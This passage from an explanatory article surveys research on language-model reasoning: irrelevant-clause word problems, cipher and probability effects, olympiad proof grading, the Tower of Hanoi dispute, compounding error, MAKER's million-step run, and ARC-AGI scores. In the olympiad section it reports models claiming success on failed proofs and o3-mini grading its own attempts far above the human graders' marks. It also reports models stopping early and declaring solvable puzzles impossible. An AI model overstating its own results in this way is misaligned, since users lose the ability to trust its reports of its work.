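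The post has not been peer reviewed, and its filter may remove the hardest fair questions along with the unfair ones, because a clause that misleads one language model may be classified as ambiguous by another. Somewhat reassuringly, the drop was still indistinguishable from zero when Opus 4.6 sorted the clauses and kept about three times as many. The obvious check would be to give the questions to schoolchildren and see how many subtract the small kiwis, but neither the post nor the Apple paper reports doing this.

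Ambiguity does not fully explain the original study's results. Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave two small models eight worked examples in which the right answer ignored an extra statement. If ambiguity were the only problem, these examples should have led the models to leave out the extra numbers. Llama3-8B did no better with them, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. The irrelevant clauses therefore probably exposed a real weakness in the small models of 2024, but they are poor evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

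### Why the probability of an answer matters

Word problems usually mention numbers because the solver needs them, so a calculation that uses every number resembles most of the solutions in the training text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues predicted failures of this general kind in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), a year before the Apple study. They reasoned that because models learn by predicting text, models should do better when the correct answer is something people are likely to write, even on tasks where that should make no difference.

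One of their eleven tasks was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, counting back 13 places from each letter, and continuing from Z after reaching A, turns "Jryy" into "Well". The procedure is the same whatever the message, so a person with a pencil would find a strange sentence about as easy as an ordinary one. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13 per cent when it was improbable.

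Bayes' rule shows how this could happen:

P(message | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | message) × P(message)

For someone who applies the cipher exactly, the first term on the right is 1 for the correct message and 0 for every other, so the second term has no effect. If a model applies it only roughly, several messages remain possible, and the second term favours the one that sounds most natural.

Models also do better on common versions of a task. Shifting each letter by 13 places is a familiar convention on the internet, and it appears online more than 100 times as often as a shift of 12. GPT-4 perfectly decoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when it was written with a shift of 13, but with a shift of 12 it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to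 Fahrenheit. When McCoy and colleagues asked it to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, an equally difficult calculation with no everyday use, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

Fresh questions remove contamination but not this effect, because a model can favour a natural-sounding sentence that appears nowhere in its training data.

The effect persists in part in the reasoning model o1-preview, even though its training also rewarded correct results. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on it. It was much better at rare versions of common tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letter of each word with 99.9 per cent accuracy, against 100 per cent for the usual first letter. On the shift cipher, though, it scored 92 per cent for the most probable answers and 47 per cent for the least probable. Both scores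 are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is no smaller than GPT-4's gap.

o1-preview also tended to write more tokens before it gave an improbable answer, another sign that it found these cases harder. A harness that let it run a short program would have removed the difficulty, because a program shifts letters without regard to what they spell. McCoy and colleagues themselves suggest adding components of this kind.

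### From final answers to proofs

By early 2025 the leading reasoning models matched strong human competitors in contests such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where each answer is a number. A correct number does not show whether a model reasoned soundly or guessed. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) therefore tested models on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full written proofs. They began within hours of the problems' release to avoid using problems already in the models' training data.

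Each model tried the six problems four times. Four graders with experience of national-level olympiad training marked the answers, two to each problem, with 7 points available per problem and 42 in all. Of the eleven models, DeepSeek-R1's May 2025 version had the highest average, 12.6 points. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini averaged 9.1 and 8.0. None of the other seven averaged more than 2. Even the leaders earned most of their points on the two easiest problems. The top score is also open to doubt, because that version of DeepSeek-R1 came out after the problems were public.

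People who cannot solve an olympiad problem generally know it, but the models almost always claimed success even when they had failed. The only exceptions Petrov and colleagues noted were two attempts by o3. In many proofs, the models checked a pattern on small numbers and declared it true for all numbers, or called a crucial step "trivial". Some errors seem to come from training that rewards a final answer in a marked box. On a problem that asked for all the whole numbers with a certain property, Alibaba's QwQ correctly worked out that every even number qualifies, then put only the number 2 in the box.

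The models also graded proofs poorly. Given a marking scheme and a correct solution, OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own attempts an average of 19.5 points, compared with 0.9 from the human graders.

Much better results followed within months. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites Google DeepMind's July 2025 announcement that an advanced version of Gemini had officially reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It also cites a paper whose title claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro was capable of winning gold there. If that is right, Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more capable than its score of 10.3 out of 42 in one test suggested, and much of the difference may have come from the prompts and software used with it. Tom Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, lists DeepSeekMath-V2 and GPT-5 among the other systems that reached gold level in 2025.

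Olympiad problems are written for gifted schoolchildren. FrontierMath, a collection run by the research organisation Epoch AI, includes much harder problems, and its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level ones. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish between the best models.

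The first score is from 50 problems and the second is from a revised set of 43, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026). The revision corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, so some correct early answers may have been marked wrong. But these errors cannot explain much of the rise. If they were about as common in Tier 4, more than half of its problems were sound from the start, and a model that could solve nearly all of those would have scored far above 5 per cent.

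Epoch keeps the FrontierMath problems private, which makes contamination less likely. However, as Petrov and colleagues point out, the benchmark grades only final answers. A correct answer doesn't show whether the model could also prove it.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it has not made public. The same model was behind the company's claim in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The manuscripts include a result on where the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, cannot equal zero. Another presents a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, for one special class of shapes. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026)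 describe the release.

Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check that every step follows from the ones before. This answers the main worry from the 2025 olympiad test, because a model cannot get an unjustified step past the checker. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim and judge whether the result is interesting. The manuscripts without formal proofs are less certain. OpenAI warns that they may contain errors, and other mathematicians have had almost no time to read them.

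### Simple problems with unfamiliar rules

A system that proves theorems could still fail at something a child can do. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) tests for such failures with a penalty shoot-out. Two teams take five shots each, and the model reads a commentary and names the winner. The researchers then change the rules so that, in one version, a team scores by missing. In others, the team with fewer points wins, the teams earn ice cream instead of points, or the players shoot a net into a ball. The prompt states all the rules, and the task requires no more than counting to five for each team.

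The researchers tested 14 models on 100 games under each set of rules. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra, got every game right, as did Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The failures came mainly from older models without special training in reasoning. Google's Gemma-2-27B named the right winner in 81 per cent of games under normal rules and 48 per cent when misses scored. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 94 per cent to 76 per cent when misses scored and the ball and net swapped places. The main test included none of the leading models of 2026.

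Some reasoning models lost their perfect scores when the prompt contained three solved examples. Under the rule that rewards misses, DeepSeek-R1 dropped to 88 per cent and Gemma-2-27B to 7 per cent. Albright and colleagues conclude that examples can interfere with following rules, but the experiment does not isolate that cause. Scores also fell under the normal rules, which contained nothing absurd, with Gemma's going from 81 per cent to 37. The questions were harder than before, because the researchers drew both the examples and the new question from the half that models had found hardest.

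Still, the drop shows that a model's accuracy can depend on the layout of a prompt as well as on the problem. The study is a good reason to test an older or cheaper model on unusual rules before relying on it, but it provides little evidence that the best current models cannot follow such rules.

### Whether a model could invent a new theory

Every proof starts from assumptions that someone has already chosen. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that language models can do induction (finding general patterns in large amounts of data) and are rapidly mastering deduction (drawing out the consequences of known rules). He argues that they lack a mechanism for abduction (inventing a new hypothesis to explain something puzzling), and that the great advances in science depend on it.

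His example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity had only one known anomaly, a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. Experiments had also shown, to about one part in a billion, that an object's resistance to being pushed matches the pull of gravity on it. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost none to reduce, and adding a planet would have been a simpler fix than curving space and time. Einstein instead started from the physical intuition that acceleration feels the same as gravity.

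Zahavy thinks that a modern model, given Einstein's assumptions, could plausibly derive the rest of the theory and calculate Mercury's orbit correctly, but that it could not come up with the assumptions itself. He proposes training on world models, which simulate how physical situations change, to give models something like the bodily experience that Einstein drew on in his thought experiments.

One reply is that AI systems have now solved problems that no one had solved before. Zahavy mentions Aristotle, a system that produced verified solutions to open research questions, and OpenAI's manuscripts, if they hold up, contain many more. These results seriously challenge the view that models only reproduce solutions from their training data, since an open problem has no published solution. They do not directly refute Zahavy, who would count a proof from existing axioms as deduction, however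 hard it was to find.

But the line between the two is less clear than his argument requires. To prove a difficult theorem, a mathematician often has to think of an intermediate claim or define a new kind of object that nothing in the problem suggests, which looks a lot like inventing a hypothesis. Abduction is also common in ordinary work, such as inferring a disease from its symptoms or working out why a program crashed, and language models can help with both. Zahavy's claim is more plausible if it concerns only new fundamental theories. Reinforcement learning may not help much there, because it needs some way to check each attempt, and no program can determine whether a new principle of physics is correct.

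Zahavy's evidence for that narrower claim is one episode in the history of physics. A more direct test would be to train a model only on text written before 1907 and see whether it arrived at Einstein's idea. If it did, Zahavy would be wrong, but a failure would be harder to interpret, since nearly every physicist alive at the time had failed too.

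## The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

In 2025, several of the Apple researchers who had altered the school problems turned to puzzles that they could lengthen without changing the rules. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that reasoning models solved the short versions, but their accuracy fell to almost zero past a certain length. Critics began replying the month it was published, and the Apple team revised the paper in response to some of their objections.

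### Four puzzles of adjustable length

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk, then moves the smaller ones on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest possible number of moves, then

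M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

The shortest solution takes 7 moves with three disks, 255 with eight and 1,023 with ten. The method is the same for any number of disks, so a larger puzzle mostly tests whether the solver can keep following it.

The study used three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers start on opposite sides of an empty square and swap sides by sliding or jumping forward, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the first actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

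Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared reasoning models with closely related models that answer without long written working. They ran Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" mode on and off, and compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They also ran OpenAI's o3-mini on some of the tests. They analysed 25 attempts by each model at each size of puzzle and allowed no tools. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A program played out each answer move by move and marked the whole answer wrong if any move was illegal.

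### What happened as the puzzles grew

On the easiest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found the right answer early and then kept going. In one example with two disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote out the correct three moves, then went over the same solution six more times. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, both kinds scored zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed at around eight disks.

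The reasoning models used more tokens for their written working as the puzzles got harder. Near the point of collapse, they unexpectedly used fewer, although they were mostly far below their token limit. The drop was clearest in o3-mini.

The researchers then put a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt. They expected this to help, because following a method should take much less work than finding one. But the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers concluded that the models have trouble carrying out exact steps and may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

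They got the same result when they supplied a method for Checker Jumping, but that evidence is weaker. The Hanoi method determines every move, whereas the Checker Jumping method is a search that tries each possible move and backs up when it gets stuck. A model that followed it would still have to work through many dead ends, so it is less surprising that the method did not help.

### Did the models run out of room?

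Lawsen (2025) replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. It argues that long answers did not fit within the models' output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, and the longer one is more than the models could write. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all results for more than 12 disks.

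The token limit cannot explain a collapse at eight disks, because the 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that most models failed well before reaching the limit, and suggests that they cut their answers short anyway. In one replication, a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". *Lost in Context* (2026) studies this kind of behaviour, using the Tower of Hanoi to measure signs of what it calls "context anxiety" in models working with long texts.

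Stopping early would produce an incomplete list of correct moves, but the models also made wrong moves. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50, and with ten disks, around move 100.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the length of the answer explains the failures. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and began each request from the position it had reached. The success rate still dropped as they added disks, and the model was struggling by about eight. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They began to struggle at four disks, and often moved disks back and forth legally without ever finishing. These results come from ten attempts per puzzle size with one model, but they suggest that shorter answers alone do not prevent the failures.

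Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models did so with very high accuracy, although he ran too few trials for firm statistics. As Shojaee and colleagues point out, such programs are probably in the models' training data. The test therefore shows that the models can produce the method, either by deriving it or by reproducing it from training data. It does not contradict the Apple result, in which models failed to carry out a method they had been given.

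### River crossings with no solution

Lawsen's other main objection was that Shojaee and colleagues had tested River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, a version that has no solution. This was a mistake, and they now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They reply that the models were already failing with three pairs and a boat for two, which takes only 11 crossings, and that the first error came at about the fourth crossing.

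This puzzle is small. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the number of possible arrangements of n pairs and a boat as 2²ⁿ⁺¹, which is 128 for three pairs, including unsafe ones. The difficulty is applying the safety rule at every step. In an example with two pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected several safe positions as unsafe, then declared a plan correct even though it left one actor with the other's agent.

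Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave it only river-crossing puzzles that have a solution. It had little trouble when the boat held two people, a version that can be solved for at most three pairs. When the boat held four, the model reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs.

The last result is less impressive than it sounds, because a simple plan works when the boat holds four. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so the plan never breaks the safety rule. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings. The model had the most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer plans work.

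River Crossing is therefore weak evidence that performance generally collapses as puzzles get longer. It does show that some reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably apply a simple rule for 11 steps, but at least one other model from the same year did much better.

### The ban on tools

In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025), three employees of the drug company Pfizer argue that the Apple study measured what models can do when handicapped by a ban on tools.

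OpenAI's o4-mini first attempted River Crossing puzzles without tools. It failed, and sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". This also weakens Lawsen's claim that models scored zero on the impossible puzzles because they correctly recognised that those puzzles had no solution, since a model that calls a puzzle impossible may simply have failed to solve it.

With tools, o4-mini solved a river-crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. It wrote a program to simulate its first plan, found that the plan broke the rules, and switched to moving people in pairs. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had the same tools but submitted an invalid plan. The comparison is based on a handful of conversations, but it suggests that tools alone are not enough, because the model still has to choose a plan and notice when that plan fails.

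Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to study how models reason. They compare their ban to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see if the students understand the method. They also doubt that a model could coordinate tools on harder problems if it can't follow steps reliably.

The ban on tools is reasonable for exposing a weakness that tools would hide. But it makes the result less useful for predicting what AI systems can do in practice, where models usually have tools. The doubt about harder problems is also less convincing, because writing a program takes different skills from carrying out a thousand steps by hand. A programmer who would lose track of a 1,000-move puzzle may have no trouble writing a program that solves it.

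### How people would do

The Apple study did not test people on the same puzzles. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of language models, welcomes the study in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) but concedes that many people make mistakes with eight disks. He replies that people invented computers to get such tedious work right, and that Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, solved the puzzle with a program in 1957. If an expensive modern system cannot do the same, he argues, the chances that models like Claude or o3 will lead to AGI "seem truly remote".

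Marcus is right that human mistakes do not excuse unreliable software. His argument about AGI is weaker, because most definitions of AGI compare machines with people, so a weakness that people share does not count against a machine. Lawsen's 15-disk test also answers Marcus directly, since people can solve the puzzle with these models by asking for a program.

Khan and colleagues think a comparison with people might also explain why the models wrote less near the point of collapse. They suggest that the models learned to give up early, much as a person probably would if told to plan thousands of moves in their head. This explanation is plausible for 12 disks but less so for eight, where the full list of moves would have fitted easily. None of the critics disputes that the models wrote less, but they do dispute what it means.

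A fair comparison would give people the method, along with pencil and paper, since the models can write down their steps. Without such a comparison, the study can show that the models are unreliable at long procedures, but not that they are worse than people.

### The arithmetic of compounding error

Even a very accurate solver will probably fail a long enough task. If the chance of getting each move right is p, the chance of getting n moves in a row right is

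P(no errors) = pⁿ

| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | less than 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% |

Khan and colleagues point out that the Apple study never compared its results with this baseline. A sharp drop in the success rate may come from a small, constant error rate, without any change in how well the model reasons. LeCun has used the same arithmetic in a broader argument against language models.

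The formula makes two assumptions. One is that each move is equally likely to be right, whatever came before it. The other is that no error gets repaired. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 99.9 per cent per move but catches and corrects a share c of its errors. Its effective error rate is then

(1 − p) × (1 − c)

If a model corrects nine out of ten of its errors, its accuracy per move rises from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, and its chance of solving the puzzle with ten disks rises from 36 to 90 per cent. Reasoning models can make such corrections in their written working before they give a final answer.

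The Apple results do not fit a constant error rate well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which requires getting about 99.9 per cent of moves right. At that rate it would have solved the eight-disk puzzle about three times in four, but its accuracy had collapsed. Its first error also sometimes came earlier with 12 disks than with ten, whereas a constant rate would put it at about the same move on average. The error rate per move must therefore have been higher in the larger puzzles.

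Shojaee and colleagues tested whether the random choice of tokens caused the collapse. They ran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness switched off, and it still collapsed at eight disks. With the usual randomness, it solved 18 per cent of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. This rules out randomness as the main cause, but not compounding error, since a model that always picks its most probable token can still pick a wrong one.

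*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reported the same collapse in models asked for the first part of a ten-disk solution. The researchers numbered the disks in a random order so that the models could not recite a memorised answer. The results fitted a mathematical model in which small random errors accumulate, and the researchers took this as evidence against a failure of reasoning. A good fit makes that explanation more likely but does not exclude others. The paper dates from January 2026, so it does not cover the stronger models released later that year.

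### Why errors become more frequent

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that needs no planning. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models in the first experiment got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without written working, even the best, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns.

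The researchers then edited the conversation record to vary how many of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more likely the model was to make another at turn 100. They call this effect self-conditioning, and larger models showed it too. It makes sense for a network that learned to continue text, because a text full of mistakes will probably contain more of them.

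Reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. So self-conditioning may not explain Apple's results, which mostly concern reasoning models. But in this experiment the models no longer had their written reasoning from earlier turns, while the models Apple tested had to produce hundreds of moves in a single answer, with all their earlier mistakes still in their context.

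Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in one turn while getting the total right at least 80 per cent of the time. Large models without written working managed no more than about six. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. These figures can't be converted directly into Tower of Hanoi moves, because a model can add numbers in any order or in groups, while each move of a disk depends on the one before. But models released within months of one another differed widely, so the length at which models collapsed in early 2025 was not a fixed limit.

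The same paper turns the compounding formula around to find the number of steps H that a model can complete with a success rate s:

H = ln s ÷ ln p

A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task of 69 steps. With 99.9 per cent accuracy per step, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, and with 99.99 per cent, 6,931. The last improvement would raise a score on one-step questions by less than a tenth of a percentage point, yet the model can complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. This could help explain why the time horizons of software agents have grown so quickly.

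Sinha and colleagues argue that people have mistaken failures of execution for failures of reasoning. Part of this disagreement is over the word "reasoning", which Shojaee and colleagues use to include the reliable execution of logical steps. Both groups found that models can have the right plan and still fail to carry it out. The distinction matters to users because checking a model's work may be enough to fix slips in execution, but a bad plan has to be replaced.

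### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this checking. It solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, non-reasoning model from OpenAI.

The system, MAKER, makes separate calls to the model for every move. Each call includes the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but no other history. The model outputs the next move and the resulting position, which ordinary software passes to the next call. This is enough information because a well-known rule for an even number of disks alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that does not involve that disk.

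For each move, the software collects answers until one has three more votes than any other. It throws away answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these are more often wrong. (Beyond about 700 tokens, around one answer in ten was wrong, compared with roughly one in 1,000 for shorter ones.) If the chance of a right answer is p and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the chance that the right answer wins is at least

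1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

The formula assumes the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to the same answer. With an accuracy of 99.9 per cent per call, a single vote per move would give almost no chance of getting through a million moves. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35 per cent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9 per cent.

Voting works only if the errors are mostly independent, because a mistake the model makes every time will win the vote. The errors were independent enough here, although one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Each vote must also cover only a small step. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves in each call, since long answers rarely match exactly. Sinha and colleagues similarly found that a majority vote on whole answers to their addition task helped very little.

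The experiment also helps to locate the problem in the Apple study. When each call handled a single move, the error rate hardly changed as the number of disks grew. A larger tower is therefore not in itself harder for a model that has the strategy and sees only the current position. *LEAD* (2026) similarly compares one long run with isolated steps, for both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The model writes the resulting position after every move, so researchers can distinguish a badly chosen move from a mistake in recording its effect.

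The million moves are poor evidence that GPT-4.1-mini can reason through a long problem. People supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and ordinary software kept track of the position and counted the votes. The model made only a small decision at each step, which it got right about 999 times in 1,000. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program could have made all the moves perfectly at almost no cost.

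But the result does undermine the use of the Apple study to argue for limits on AI systems in general. A model that fails after 100 moves on its own can be part of a system that makes a million without error. It is uncertain how far this extends beyond puzzles, because few jobs have a known strategy, steps small enough to vote on and answers that can match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how a system could find the best way to divide up a task by itself, which would require much more reasoning than moving the disks.

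## ARC-AGI and the learning of unfamiliar tasks

The Tower of Hanoi has a well-known method, and the Apple researchers put it in the prompt. In the ARC-AGI tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, the solver has to work out the rules and the method from a few examples or by trial and error. Language models did badly on each of the three versions at first, and the best models now score above 90 per cent on all three. On the newest version, though, the score depends heavily on the software around the model.

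### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet explained his reasoning in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A chess program can beat every human player and be unable to do anything else. Developers can reach almost any level of skill at a known task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice, so the skill mostly reflects what they put in. It is weak evidence of how the system would handle a task they had not prepared it for.

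He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its weighting terms, his formula has roughly this form:

intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalization ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are the relevant knowledge that a system starts with, and experience is the practice it gets. The difficulty of generalization is how far the task goes beyond that practice. Suppose two programs play a new game equally well, one after 20 rounds and the other after 20 million. A test of playing strength would give them the same score, but the formula gives the first a much higher one. A program that has memorized the answers gets no credit for them, because the task doesn't go beyond its experience.

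No one can calculate these quantities exactly, so Chollet built a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Its puzzles are new to the solver and need only knowledge that people have from early childhood, such as what an object is and how to count.

The test captures only part of the definition, because it limits what a system has seen of a particular puzzle but does not count the huge amount of text a language model trained on beforehand. Matching a person on ARC shows that a model can solve new puzzles of this kind, but not that it learned as efficiently as the person did over a lifetime.

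### Puzzles made of coloured grids

Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every square right. Here is a small made-up puzzle in which each grid is a single row of five squares:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | red, black, black, grey, black | red, red, red, grey, black |
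| Example 2 | blue, black, black, black, black | blue, blue, blue, blue, blue |
| Test | green, black, grey, black, black | ? |

After the first example, the rule could be "copy the first colour into the next two squares". The second example rules that out, because the blue goes all the way to the end. A simple rule that fits both is that the colour spreads right until it meets a grey square, so the answer is green, green, grey, black, black. Neither example contains green, so the solver also has to realise that the particular colour doesn't matter.

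*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, reports that scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20 per cent until 2024. The highest score in that year's competition, which limited the computing power entrants could use, was 55.5 per cent. Several models now score 98.5 per cent, according to *Results*, the scoreboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, combines several rules in one puzzle. In the example above, a grey square might turn the line downwards and a yellow one might change its colour, so the solver would have to discover both rules and apply them in the right order. The best language models scored about 3 per cent in May 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached 92.5 per cent in July 2026, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8 per cent in November.

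The winning score in the annual competition rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026 (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). According to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, their system used open-source AI and had no internet access. The ability to solve these tasks is therefore no longer limited to the largest companies' models.

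Faisal also mentions a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by the standards of language models, that was trained from scratch and scored 35.69 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. That would have been an exceptionally high score for any system in early 2025. The result suggests that a system can solve many of these puzzles without a language model's broad knowledge, which makes a high score weaker evidence of general intelligence.

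### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year, calls this the first major change of format since 2019. At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and has a set of permitted actions. The player is not told what the actions do, which object they control or how to win. One game is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols, which the player has to discover by moving around. Later levels combine the same mechanics in harder ways.

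Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private" games for tests run by the organisers, and 55 are reserved for the competition (*Schema*, 2026). Keeping most of them hidden makes it hard for a developer to train a model on the actual games.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI system took to complete it, the score for the level is

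S = (h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 115 per cent

ARC-AGI-3 scores each completed level by dividing the baseline number of actions by the number the system took and squaring the result. If the baseline is 10, a system that takes 20 actions gets 25 per cent, and in an example from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Squaring the ratio penalizes systems that try everything until something works. A level the system fails to complete scores zero, and later levels count for more. Time spent thinking does not lower the score, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, because only actions in the game count.

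This makes the scores easy to misread. A model that finished every level with about 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline would score 7.8 per cent, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer Alberto took Sol's score to mean that it solved fewer than one game in ten.

The human baseline also needs careful reading, because it leaves out people who gave up. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the baseline for a level as the median number of actions among players who completed it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that every game had people who solved it, not that everyone solved every game. The baseline also seems to have been stricter at launch, when The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained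 humans* described it as the second-best result among ten first-time players.

### From half a per cent to 81

The table shows scores on the semi-private games. The Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses are two versions of the software that connects a model to the games.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | about 0.5% | – |
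| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The Standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal's news report. ARC Prize lists 97.7 per cent for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. That score is presumably from the Provider Adapter, since Faisal gives 81.2 per cent for the Standard harness.

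GPT-5.6 had already scored 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 when it scored 7.8 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games, so skill at the grid puzzles didn't carry over to games that a model has to explore. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, a weaker model, showed a similar gap in November, scoring 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

The quick rise since July could mean that models became better at learning in general, or that developers trained them on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports both views. ARC Prize credited Opus 5's jump to stronger logical reasoning. But Anthropic did not explain the gain, and it developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on games of the same type without seeing the hidden ones.

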